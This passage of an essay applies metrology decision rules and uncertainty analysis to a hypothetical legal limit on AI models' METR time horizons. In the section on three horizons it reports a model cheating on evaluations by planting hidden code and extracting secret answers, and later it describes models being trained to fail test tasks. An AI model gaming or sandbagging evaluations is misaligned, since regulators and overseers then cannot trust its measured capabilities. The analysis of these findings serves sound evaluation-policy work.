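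Metrologists usually don't take this step. Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2020) wrote *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* for chemists who test materials with several components. They note that risk managers define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, but their own risk calculations leave out severity and count only the probabilities of wrong decisions.

The next table turns cost ratios into acceptance limits for the invented 8-hour limit, with u = 0.35.

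| Wrongful pass compared with wrongful failure | Required conformance probability | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
| equally bad | 50% | 8.0 hours |
| 3 times as bad | 75% | 6.3 hours |
| 9 times | 90% | 5.1 hours |
| 19 times | 95% | 4.5 hours |
| 99 times | 99% | 3.5 hours |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 2.7 hours |

The acceptance limit falls slowly as the ratio grows. An official who chose a ratio of 10 would set a limit of 5.0 hours, and one who chose 100 would set it at 3.5 hours. Reducing u from 0.35 to 0.2 would change the limit by about as much.

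To decide about a particular model, a regulator needs to know only whether the ratio is above or below p/(1 − p), where passing and failing the model have the same expected loss. The next table gives this value for METR's estimates, using the probabilities already found.

| AI model | Conformance probability | Pass if a wrongful pass is less than this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 39 |
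| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | under 2.5% | under 0.03 |

Anyone who thinks a wrongful pass is at least as bad as a wrongful failure should fail the last three models. The only real dispute is over Opus 4.5, where the decision depends on whether the cost ratio is above or below 5.

### Which error is worse

The main reason to choose a high ratio, as with a guard band, is that a wrongful failure mostly causes delay, while some wrongful passes are irreversible. Another reason is that the people harmed by a dangerous model had no say in the decision, whereas the developer chose to build the model and stood to profit from it.

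The best argument for a low ratio is that most wrongly passed models are only slightly over the limit. Danger presumably doesn't jump at 8 hours, so a model at 8.5 hours does little more harm than a lawful one at 7.5. In the population worked through below, half of the models that simple acceptance wrongly passes have true horizons under 9.1 hours, and nine in ten are under 11.5. The legislature may also have already built a margin into the limit. If it chose 8 hours because it feared models at 16, a high ratio would add a second margin for the same risk.

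A regulator may also underestimate the harm of delaying a lawful model, because the people the model would have helped are harder to identify than the victims of a bad approval.

The near-miss argument is sound for precise tests but weaker for imprecise ones. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of breaking the limit, one measured with u = 0.17 and the other with u = 0.6. If the first is over the limit, its horizon has about a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 9.6 hours. If the second is over, its horizon has about the same chance of exceeding 15 hours. The cost rule treats the two models alike because it assigns the same loss to every breach. A regulator who uses a single ratio should therefore also cap the uncertainty, or replace L_FA with a loss that grows with the true horizon and average it over the distribution.

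### Adding up errors over a population

A legislature that writes one acceptance limit into law is deciding about every model that developers will submit, so it also needs the global risk, which averages the errors over a population. The calculation requires two distributions. The first, g₀(η), describes the true values of the items before anyone measures them. The second describes what the test reads when the true value is η, and it determines the probability that such an item passes. For an upper limit T, the global risks are

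R_C = ∫ g₀(η) × Pr(pass | η) dη, over all η above T,

R_P = ∫ g₀(η) × (1 − Pr(pass | η)) dη, over all η up to T.

The first integral multiplies the share of the population at each true value beyond the limit by its chance of passing, and adds up the results. The second does the same for lawful items, using their chance of failing. If measurement errors are normal, Pr(pass | η) is Φ((A − η)/u), where A is the acceptance limit, or Φ((ln A − ln η)/u) for a time horizon.

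OIML's text of JCGM 106 gives the example of a factory that makes resistors. Each resistor must have a resistance between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms. The machine's output is centred on 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% of the resistors are out of specification. The company decides that a better machine would cost too much and instead inspects the output, using an ohmmeter with a standard uncertainty u of 0.04 ohms. It sets each acceptance limit 0.02 ohms inside the specification limit, which is a quarter of the expanded uncertainty U.

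The integrals give a consumer's risk of 1% and a producer's risk of 7%. Of every 100 resistors, 90 are good and 10 are bad. The inspection passes 83 of the good ones and one of the bad ones. About 1% of the resistors that customers receive are bad, compared with 10% if there were no inspection, and the company throws away 7 good resistors along with the 9 bad ones.

In the second example, a manufacturer of ball bearings wants a consumer's risk of at most 0.1% and works backwards to an acceptance limit. A bearing's radial error, a small unwanted wobble, must not exceed 2 micrometres. The error averages 1 micrometre across the bearings, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Since it can't be negative, JCGM 106 describes it with a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long upper tail. About 4.2% of the bearings are out of specification. The test has a standard uncertainty u of 0.25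 micrometres.

The guide writes the guard band's width as rU, calculates the risk for many values of r and reads the required r off a graph, because no formula gives the width directly. Meeting the target requires r of about 0.65, which puts the acceptance limit at 1.7 micrometres and the producer's risk at 7.5%.

A resistor exactly on the acceptance limit has about a 16% chance of being bad. Under the cost rule, that limit is best for a company that believes shipping a bad resistor costs about 5 times as much as scrapping a good one. A bearing on its limit has about a 3% chance of being bad, so its limit is best for a company that believes shipping a bad bearing costs about 30 times as much as scrapping a good one.

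### A percentage of what?

As the earlier example of 1,000 inspected items showed, definitions of global risk use three different denominators, and the JCGM 106 glossary doesn't appear to match the calculation in the same document.

The bearing example has the same problem. Its producer's risk of 7.5% means that 75 of every 1,000 bearings produced conform but fail inspection, because the integral covers all bearings. The text instead says that 75 of every 1,000 bearings "that fail inspection" conform. Recomputing the integral gives about 116 failures per 1,000 bearings, of which 75 conform and 41 do not, so about 64% of the rejected bearings conform. The 0.1% target is also a fraction of all production, though the text describes it as a fraction of the non-conforming bearings. The inspection passes about 2.4% of the non-conforming bearings.

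*A Guard-Band Strategy for Managing False-Accept Risk* (2014), a white paper by Michael Dobbert of the instrument maker Keysight, has the same mismatch. It defines false-accept risk as the probability that an out-of-tolerance device will appear to be in tolerance, but its integral, like the guide's, covers all devices.

A NASA measurement handbook defines "unconditional" false-accept risk as the share of all items that are bad and accepted, and "conditional" risk as the share of accepted items that are bad. The conditional risk is always larger, because it is the unconditional risk divided by the probability of acceptance. According to the handbook, it seems odd to call the unconditional risk the consumer's risk, since a consumer sees only accepted items, but nobody developed the conditional version until the late 1970s, and by then professionals were used to the other.

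The expected loss per submission, L_FA × R_C + L_FR × R_P, is correct only if both risks are shares of all submissions. SigmaZone, a software maker, explains in its help pages that shares of all parts can be added because they have the same denominator. Someone deciding how far to trust the list of approved models needs instead the share of approved models that are over the limit.

### Comparing the rules on one population

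Suppose the true horizons of submitted models follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 4 hours and a log spread of 0.70. Like the limit, this population is invented. About two thirds of the models lie between 2 and 8 hours, and 16% are over the limit. With u = 0.35, simple acceptance wrongly passes about 3.5% of all submissions and wrongly fails about 6%. The wrongly passed models make up 22% of those over the limit and 4.3% of those approved.

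The table's losses are in units of one wrongful failure, so a wrongful pass counts as 1 unit in the fifth column and 19 in the sixth.

| Rule | Acceptance limit | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Loss per 100 submissions, equal costs | Loss per 100 submissions, 19:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every model | none | 16.1% | 0% | 16.1 | 306 |
| Guarded rejection, 95% | 14.2 hours | 11.2% | 0.3% | 11.5 | 212 |
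| Best limit for equal costs | 9.5 hours | 5.7% | 3.0% | 8.7 | 111 |
| Simple acceptance | 8.0 hours | 3.5% | 6.2% | 9.7 | 73 |
| Best limit for 19:1 | 5.0 hours | 0.4% | 23.1% | 23.5 | 31 |
| Guarded acceptance, 95% | 4.5 hours | 0.2% | 28.1% | 28.4 | 32 |

The 95% guard band removes nearly all wrongful passes but wrongly fails more than a quarter of all submissions. It produces more errors in total than passing every model without a test, so it is worth using only if wrongful passes are much worse than wrongful fails. Its loss is lower than that of simple acceptance only when a wrongful pass is more than about 7 times as bad as a wrongful fail.

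When wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a model are equally bad, the best acceptance limit is 9.5 hours, above the legal limit of 8. In this population, more models lie just below 8 hours than just above, so a reading of 8 is more likely to come from a model under the limit that measured high than from one over the limit that measured low. When both distributions are normal, JCGM 106 combines the measurement and the population mean in an average that weights each by one over its variance. Here, on the log scale, the measurement has a weight of 80% and the population mean 20%. A model measured at 8 hours therefore gets a combined estimate of 7.0 hours, and its chance of being over the limit is 33%, instead of the 50% that the measurement alone would give.

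The same adjustment raises the limit for a 19:1 ratio from 4.5 to 5.0 hours, but it only reduces the loss from 32 units per 100 submissions to 31. A more precise test would save much more. If u fell to 0.2, the 95% guard band would wrongly fail about 15% of submissions, and the loss at 19:1 would drop to 17 units. The more precise test would be worth buying if its extra cost per submission were less than about 15% of the loss from one wrongful failure.

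### The 2% rule in American calibration

ANSI/NCSL Z540.3, a 2006 American standard for calibrating measuring equipment, caps this kind of risk at 2%. Fluke Calibration, which makes calibration instruments, quotes clause 5.3 as requiring that the probability of incorrect acceptance "shall not exceed 2% and shall be documented". The wording doesn't specify what the 2% is a percentage of, such as all devices tested or only those accepted. Where computing the risk is impractical, the standard instead allows a test uncertainty ratio of at least 4:1. The NASA handbook calls this fallback crude because it doesn't hold the risk to any particular level. For example, if every device is in tolerance before the test, the false-accept risk is zero whatever the ratio.

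For AI models, the acceptance limit would depend heavily on whether wrongful passes are counted as a share of all submissions, of approved models, or of models over the legal limit. In the invented population, holding wrongful passes to 2% of all submissions allows an acceptance limit of 6.9 hours. Holding them to 2% of approved models lowers it to 6.4 hours, and holding them to 2% of models over the legal limit lowers it to 4.8 hours.

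The standard's handbook offers several methods of compliance. According to *Decision Rule Guidance* (2026) from Morehouse, another instrument maker, Method 1 estimates the risk from data on a population of devices, and Method 6 is a formula that Dobbert derived. He wanted a rule that didn't depend on such data, because records of similar devices may not exist or may not represent the device being tested.

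Keysight's paper explains how the formula works. If almost every device is in tolerance, there are few bad ones to accept. If the devices are spread far beyond the limits, most of the bad ones are far enough out of tolerance for the test to catch them. The risk of accepting a bad device peaks between these extremes. At a test uncertainty ratio of 4:1, the worst case is 2.28%, when about 65% of the devices are in tolerance, and a guard band of 5% of U lowers it to 2%. At 2:1, the worst case is 4.2%, and lowering it to 2% takes a guard band of 28% of U. A guard band of the full U would also satisfy the standard, with a risk under 0.15%, but it would reject many more good devices.

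Dobbert's formula assumes a two-sided tolerance and a bell-shaped population centred inside it. Neither assumption holds for a limit that applies only to long horizons. If every submitted model were slightly above 8 hours, simple acceptance would pass nearly half of them. Without any assumption about the population, the regulator knows only that a model above the limit is less likely to pass than one exactly on it. To keep the global risk under 2% for every possible population, the regulator must give a model exactly on the limit at most a 2% chance of passing, which means k = 2.05 and an acceptance limit of 3.9 hours. This is lower than 6.9 hours because the regulator doesn't know which models will be submitted.

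### The trouble with a population of AI models

Global risk calculations suit a factory because its output is stable. JCGM 106 bases the population on a sample from a stable process and warns that describing the population reliably usually takes a large sample, which may not be available. AI developers release few models, and each is a new product. If ten models came from the invented population, we could estimate its median from their measured horizons only to within a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

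The population of models also changes over time. If the median time horizon doubled from 4 to 8 hours in four months, as it might for the fastest-improving models, simple acceptance would wrongly pass 7.4% of submissions instead of 3.5%. The 6.9-hour acceptance limit that met the 2% target would wrongly pass 4.1%. The 95% guard band would wrongly pass 0.4% instead of 0.2%. Its rate can never exceed 5%, because a model over the legal limit never has more than a 5% chance of passing.

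A company that knows the acceptance limit also has a reason to train its models to just under it, so more models would fall near the limit after the law took effect. If submissions had a median time horizon of 7.5 hours and a log spread of only 0.2, simple acceptance would wrongly pass 13% of them and wrongly fail 20%, so one decision in three would be wrong. A guard band would probably shift the cluster lower, and the regulator would have to estimate the new population before knowing how well the rule worked.

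The calculation of conditional risk in the NASA handbook assumes that nobody repairs a rejected item and puts it back into service. Developers would remove abilities from rejected models and submit them again, so the calculation would have to include these repaired models. METR's errors also run in the same direction for different models, so an average of 3.5% might mean no wrongful passes for several years followed by several in one month.

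Ignoring the population is also an assumption, because a conformance probability that uses only the measurement treats all horizons as about equally likely beforehand. Regulators usually know more than that. The NASA handbook argues that an item's probability of being in tolerance before the test often affects the risk more than anything else, and it calls methods that leave this out deficient. It recommends a Bayesian calculation for each item, which combines prior knowledge with the reading, and accepts a calculation from the measurement alone only when nothing is known about the item beforehand.

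That advice is hard to apply in law. Under a Bayesian rule, two models with the same measured horizon and the same uncertainty could get different verdicts because one developer had a history of stronger models, or because rivals had released stronger models that month. A developer could reasonably object that the regulator should judge its model on its own results. Similarly, Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021) argue in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* that global risk measures risk in future measurements, so it arguably doesn't fit the definition of calibration, which concerns a measurement already made.

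Specific risk needs much less information. UKAS calculates it from the reading, the uncertainty and the limit, with no data on other items. An article in Quality Magazine recommends that laboratories replace more than 13 recognised decision rules with two. The first, Method 5 in the Z540.3 handbook, controls the specific risk of each result. The true risk at a reading still depends on which models are common, but ignoring this causes only a modest error for a guarded rule. For example, a model measured at 4.5 hours has a nominal 5% risk of being over the limit, but the true risk is 2.8% if the population's median is 4 hours and 7.1% if it is 8 hours.

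A regulator could therefore set the acceptance limit from a publicly stated cost ratio and the specific risk, then use estimates of the population of models to check how many wrongful passes and failures the rule is probably producing. If the estimates showed many lawful models failing, the regulator could buy better measurements or reconsider the ratio, without letting other developers' submissions change the verdict on any model.

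## Whether a time horizon has a true value that a limit can refer to

The decision rules so far assume that a model has one true time horizon, which is measured with some error. That assumption is safe for the mercury in a sample of waste water, because the sample contains a definite amount even if nobody knows it exactly. It is less safe for an AI model, which could have several true horizons depending on what "time horizon" means. If some were below the invented 8-hour limit and others above it, the probability that "the true horizon" is within the limit would have no definite meaning.

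### The conditions for using JCGM 106

JCGM 106, as published by OIML, applies only when one or two tolerance limits separate the permitted values of a property from the rest. The evaluator must be able to measure the property and express the result as a probability distribution, or as a best estimate with an interval of stated probability. The guide also assumes that the evaluator has corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects. The property must be a single number, defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value".

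An 8-hour limit is a tolerance limit, and METR's intervals have the right form. The condition that a time horizon has a unique true value is harder to meet.

JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology, in its entry *true quantity value*, defines a true value as one that is consistent with the definition of the quantity. Since no definition specifies everything, a range of values usually fits. For example, a steel rod a metre long grows by about 0.03 millimetres when it warms from 20 to 23 °C, so "the length of the rod" has a range of true values until the definition specifies a temperature.

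Definitional uncertainty is the uncertainty that results from the limited detail in a quantity's definition (JCGM, 2012). No measurement of the quantity can have a smaller uncertainty, and any change to the definition changes it. A quantity has an essentially unique true value when its definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other sources of uncertainty. JCGM notes that when the definition allows a range of true values that is not small compared with the other uncertainty, a measured value often estimates the average or median of that range.

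Metrologists disagree about how much weight to give to unique true values. JCGM's 2023 introduction to the GUM describes measurement uncertainty as doubt about "the true value" of the measurand. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object that this wording would exclude most everyday measurands, because they have some definitional uncertainty. They would rather develop mathematical tools that can handle a range of values.

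Nearly all definitions are incomplete, so a critic can't dismiss time horizons on that ground alone. The critic has to show that the range of values the definition allows is large compared with the measurement error, which is about a factor of 2 in each direction for METR's better estimates.

### How much the words "time horizon" leave open

The largest differences come from the kind of task. METR originally measured horizons on software and research tasks. When it applied the same method elsewhere, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for visual computer use, where the agent works from images of a screen, were 40 to 100 times lower. One reason is that models perceive images poorly. A model with an 8-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of 5 to 12 minutes on these tasks, and each figure would be correct for its own population of tasks. If a law didn't name the population,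 a developer could choose the one that gave the lowest horizon.

Even within software, METR's main collection covers only self-contained tasks that need no prior knowledge of a particular codebase, whereas much real work is poorly specified and depends on colleagues. A main author of METR's original paper concedes that the distribution behind the collection is "not super well-defined". He thinks there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person. This is less of a problem for an 8-hour limit, since people finish many 8-hour tasks on their own.

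For some populations of tasks, a horizon may not exist. The method works only if success becomes less likely as tasks take humans longer. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, and found that a job's price did not correlate with the success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for engineering hours, and METR's author writes that he doesn't know why the correlation is missing. If success on these jobs doesn't depend on human time, the fitted slope β is close to zero, and the formula ln h = a/β gives no stable value for the horizon h.

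Human time is only a proxy for how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal limit of 10 minutes would fall in the flat stretch, where human time is a poor guide to difficulty. An 8-hour limit avoids that stretch, but most of the task lengths near 8 hours are expert guesses.

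The measured horizon also depends on whose times METR uses and how it averages them. METR times skilled professionals, but it notes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If they took half as long on every task, using their times would turn a 12-hour horizon into a 6-hour one without any change in the model. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating someone who gave up after 5 hours as evidence that the task takes longer than 5 hours would increase the measured lengths. Using the ordinary mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, so a model measured at 7 hours would measure about 8.75 and cross the limit.

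### Three horizons for one model

Different ways of scoring cheating have produced the widest spread in time horizon estimates for a single model on a single set of tasks. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its own agent software. It defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

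METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The two higher estimates both lie outside the interval for the lowest one. That interval accounts for the chance selection of tasks, but the evaluator's scoring convention changes the estimate more. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

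All three estimates exceed 8 hours. But if a sanction required the whole interval to lie above the limit, a regulator could act on the estimate that discards cheating, whose interval starts at 13 hours, but not on the standard estimate, whose interval starts at 5 hours.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is cautious when the aim is to avoid overstating what a model can do. Under a legal upper limit, however, this helps a model that cheats to pass by lowering its measured horizon, including on tasks it could have solved honestly. A regulator would do better to treat a test with a high rate of cheating as invalid, repair the environment and run those tasks again.

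### Quantities that a procedure defines

When a property's value depends on how it is measured, metrologists' standard solution is to make the procedure part of the definition. A report by the international committee on chemical and biological measurement (CCQM, 2019) covers these "method-defined measurands". It uses the ISO 17034 definition, under which a documented and widely accepted procedure defines the quantity, and only results from the same procedure can be compared. The report's examples include pH, the catalytic activity of enzymes and the moisture in grain.

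Hardness is a familiar example of a quantity defined by how it is measured. In a Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of metal with specified forces and converts the depth of the dent into a number. A different cone or force would give a different number, and there is no underlying true hardness to show which is right. The octane number of petrol similarly depends on the standard test engine in which technicians compare the fuel with reference mixtures. Engineers routinely specify limits on both quantities.

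These precedents answer the objection that a time horizon depends on human choices. Rockwell hardness also depends on choices, but it has an essentially unique value because everyone makes the same ones. A quantity can also be useful without having meaningful ratios. JCGM's vocabulary lists Rockwell C hardness and octane number as *ordinal quantities*, which people can rank but whose differences and ratios have no physical meaning.

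Applying a legal limit requires only that horizons be ranked, because stretching part of the scale without changing the order doesn't change the conformance probability. The finding that a tenfold increase in horizon means different things at different lengths therefore doesn't undermine an 8-hour limit, though it does undermine the claim that a model with a 16-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with an 8-hour horizon.

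Laboratories can use the same named procedure and still get different results. *Developing Definitions of Conventional Hardness Tests for Use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Song and colleagues) describes how an international working group wrote common definitions of the Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop tests for the institutes that standardise hardness measurement. Some uncertainty remains even with a definition. NIST, the United States' national metrology institute, advises that when a result is defined by its measurement method, its uncertainty depends on how repeatable and reproducible it is and on how well the laboratory is believed to have followed the method. For a time horizon, a cheating attempt that reviewers missed would be a failure to follow the method, even if the law defined cheating perfectly.

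### What a legal definition would have to fix

To give "the 50% time horizon" one value, a law would have to make at least seven choices, in its text or in a technical annex. The last column shows how much some of these choices have changed published horizons.

| Item | What the definition must state | Difference it has made |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | The tasks and their version | GPT-5's horizon was 1.6 times longer on METR's newer collection |
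| Human baselines | Who does the tasks, how to treat failures, and how to average the times | About 1.25 times, for the type of average alone |
| Success rate | 50%, 80% or another rate | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 10 times longer at 50% than at 80% |
| Agent scaffold | The software, tools and prompts around the model | Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.3 times longer with newer software, on the older tasks |
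| Compute budget | The tokens, time and money allowed for each attempt | – |
| Cheating | What counts as cheating and how to score it | GPT-5.6 Sol's was 6 to more than 20 times longer under the non-standard methods |
| Fitting method | The curve, the weights and the version of the code | Up to 1.25 times, from METR's March 2026 correction |

The success rate and the fitting method are the easiest to specify, because they need only a number and a published program. Rules for cheating are harder to specify. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so if a law fixed only the scoring, prompts and wording could still affect the result.

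The scaffold and the compute budget raise a problem that hardness tests don't have. An agent with better tools and a larger budget can try more approaches and check its own work, so its horizon will usually be longer. A developer facing an upper limit would prefer to test with a weak scaffold and a small budget, but customers could use better scaffolds and larger budgets after release. A law could instead require the strongest scaffold available at the time of the test. The result would better reflect the real danger, but the procedure would change every few months, and results for two models tested a year apart would no longer be comparable.

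Human baselines are the most expensive item to fix for new tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that human studies can't keep pace with new benchmarks, and that METR's estimates for other domains rely on strong assumptions about how tasks are structured. It proposes estimating task difficulty from AI models' results and calibrating that scale against human times. This would make adding tasks cheaper, but a task's assigned length might then depend on which models supplied the results, which would be a weakness in a legal standard.

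### The price of a fixed definition

A definition that settled all seven items would make the time horizon reproducible, but it might no longer reflect the capability that worried the legislature.

Food chemists face the same problem with protein. The Kjeldahl method estimates the protein in a food sample by measuring its nitrogen and multiplying by an agreed factor, which varies with the type of food. CCQM found that the result was not a stable reference, because it depended on these factors, and recommended defining the measurand more narrowly as the amount of nitrogen. That definition matches what the method measures, but buyers care about protein. In 2008, Chinese suppliers exploited the difference between nitrogen and protein by adding melamine, a nitrogen-rich chemical, to diluted milk so that it would pass protein tests, and many infants fell ill.

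Success on tasks that a program can score corresponds to nitrogen here, and the ability to do long, valuable or dangerous work in the world corresponds to protein. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did badly on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

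Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence comes from companies' reports about their own staff and tools, so it has population problems too. If he is right, an 8-hour limit on benchmark tasks would stop models whose horizon on ordinary research is much shorter than 8 hours.

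Training on the test could cause errors in the opposite direction. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but under an upper limit they would have a reason to lower them. If the suite were public, a developer could train a model to fail those tasks while keeping its other abilities, and the model would wrongly pass. Keeping the tasks private, as METR mostly does, reduces that danger, but a developer whose model was judged over the limit would find it hard to challenge the result.

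A suite also becomes outdated as models improve. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage within one or two years. If a statute required the same suite to be used indefinitely, later models would pass nearly every task in it, so it could no longer be used to measure their horizons accurately.

Replacing the suite avoids this but changes what the limit means. A law that referred only to "METR's time horizon" would have changed without a vote when Kinniment and colleagues published the November 2026 update. A regulator could try to convert the limit by testing the same models on the old and new suites. GPT-5's horizon rose by a factor of 1.55 when METR changed its tasks in January, so an 8-hour limit on the old tasks would become 12.4 hours on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by a factor of 1.1, which would give 8.9 hours. The conversion would need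 many models, and the result might still depend on which ones the regulator chose.

CCQM admits a method-defined measurand to BIPM's database of calibration services only if it has an internationally agreed definition and a reference that stays stable over time. A time horizon currently has neither. Those criteria don't restrict what a country may write into law, however. National oven methods for measuring moisture in grain vary widely in procedure and results, and national bodies give their own methods legal force. Two countries could likewise set 8-hour limits on different task suites, but these would be different limits, and a pass in one country would not show compliance in the other.

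### Naming the suite or naming the capability

A legislature could define the measurand as the horizon that a fixed procedure gives on a named suite, or as the model's horizon on all software work of a certain kind, with the suite serving as a sample. The choice changes how much uncertainty must be counted.

If the suite itself defines the time horizon, an evaluator no longer has to consider what other tasks METR might have written, and most of the published interval disappears. With the earlier split of the variance, 90% from the choice of tasks and 10% from luck, u falls from 0.35 to √0.1 × 0.35, or 0.11. The acceptance limit for 95% conformance probability rises from 4.5 hours to 8 × exp(−1.645 × 0.11), or 6.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, measured at 5.3 hours, would fail under the 4.5-hour limit and pass under the 6.7-hour limit, although the model, the evidence and any danger to the public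 would be the same.

A narrow definition therefore satisfies JCGM 106's condition but makes the assurance look stronger than it is. A 95% probability that a model would score below 8 hours on 228 particular tasks does not imply a 95% probability that it falls below 8 hours on similar work. The broader definition keeps the wide guard band, which is an advantage for a safety law. It also needs a written description of the work that is detailed enough for someone to draw new tasks from the same population, and METR has not yet supplied one.

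Chemists use both approaches for pH. No thermodynamically valid method can measure the underlying quantity, the activity of hydrogen ions, so an international convention supplies the missing part of the calculation. CCQM explains that laboratories can follow the convention as the operational definition, or add an uncertainty for the convention to link the result to the international system of units. A regulator could similarly measure horizons with a fixed procedure and have the guard band also cover the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

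A law that says only "a time horizon of 8 hours" does not refer to a single true value, because changing the domain, success rate or cheating convention can alter the figure by a factor of 6 to 100, far more than the measurement error. This objection is weaker against a law that specifies all three and covers only software. Such a law would still have to specify the version of the tasks and the human protocol, because the remaining choices each change the horizon by a factor of about 1.25 to 1.6, which is within METR's error bars but too large to ignore.

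Engineers accept hardness and octane numbers because long experience connects them with worn parts and knocking engines. Nobody has yet established a similar connection between a model's time horizon and the harm the model can cause. To find one, researchers would have to compare models' horizons with what the models later did in use, and keep the measurement procedure stable long enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

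## Whether the published interval states the whole uncertainty

Even if a law settled every item in the definition of a time horizon, the regulator would still need a realistic u, because every guard band is a multiple of it. With u = 0.35, a model measured at 4.5 hours has a 5% risk that its true horizon is above the hypothetical 8-hour limit. If u were really 0.45, the risk would be 10%, and readers could not tell this from the published figures.

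METR's 95% interval mainly reflects uncertainty from which tasks METR happened to collect. Every bootstrap round uses the same type of curve and the same recorded task lengths, so the interval can miss errors in either. JCGM 106 assumes that the standard uncertainty u accounts for such errors and that the evaluator has already corrected any known ones.

### How metrologists build an uncertainty budget

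Under the GUM, the general guide to measurement uncertainty, an evaluator draws up an uncertainty budget, which lists everything that could make the result wrong and gives a standard uncertainty for each item. The evaluator calculates some of these uncertainties from repeated measurements (Type A evaluation) and bases the others on judgement or outside information, such as a calibration certificate (Type B). If the evaluator knows only that an error lies within a range, the GUM treats every value in the range as equally likely, so the standard uncertainty is the width of the range divided by √12.

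The variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …).

Metrologists call this combining in quadrature. Components of 0.35 and 0.12 combine to 0.37, so a small component barely matters beside a large one.

Evaluators should correct for known errors rather than widen the interval to cover them, because the wider interval would still be centred on the wrong value. If a thermometer reads 0.3 degrees too high, the evaluator subtracts 0.3 from each reading and includes only the uncertainty about the 0.3 in the uncertainty budget. Mistakes such as software bugs don't belong in the budget, so the evaluator has to find and fix them.

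ILAC's (2021) guidelines on measurement uncertainty in testing suggest that laboratories declare any component they can't reasonably evaluate. The sample disclaimer states that the reported uncertainty leaves out sampling. METR's interval covers the sampling of tasks, so its disclaimer would instead list the choice of curve and most of the uncertainty about human times.

### METR's sensitivity analysis

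METR examined these omissions in March 2026, soon after it corrected a mistaken penalty on steep slopes. The bootstrap hadn't revealed that mistake because every round repeated it. The corrected figures need no allowance for it, though METR acknowledges that finding one mistake raises concerns about others.

The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. METR showed this effect by altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better.

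METR then tried eleven alternatives, including curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. Across these methods, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6 and by less for most other models. METR also left out one family of tasks at a time and used each method to predict the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that this version beat METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures.

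Task lengths were the least certain part of the analysis. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. These errors tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. The bootstrap captures some of the scatter, since resampling the tasks also resamples the errors in their lengths, but it can't reveal the bias because each resample contains about as much noise as the original.

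METR estimated the bias with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added random noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extended the trend backwards to estimate what they would be with no noise. This lowered the standard method's estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR concludes that removing the noise might cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

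| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise-adjusted, standard method | 7 h 38 min |
| Noise-adjusted, same slope for every model | 7 h 51 min |
| Noise-adjusted, Weibull curve (borrowed from survival analysis) | 6 h 49 min |
| Noise-adjusted, standard method, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

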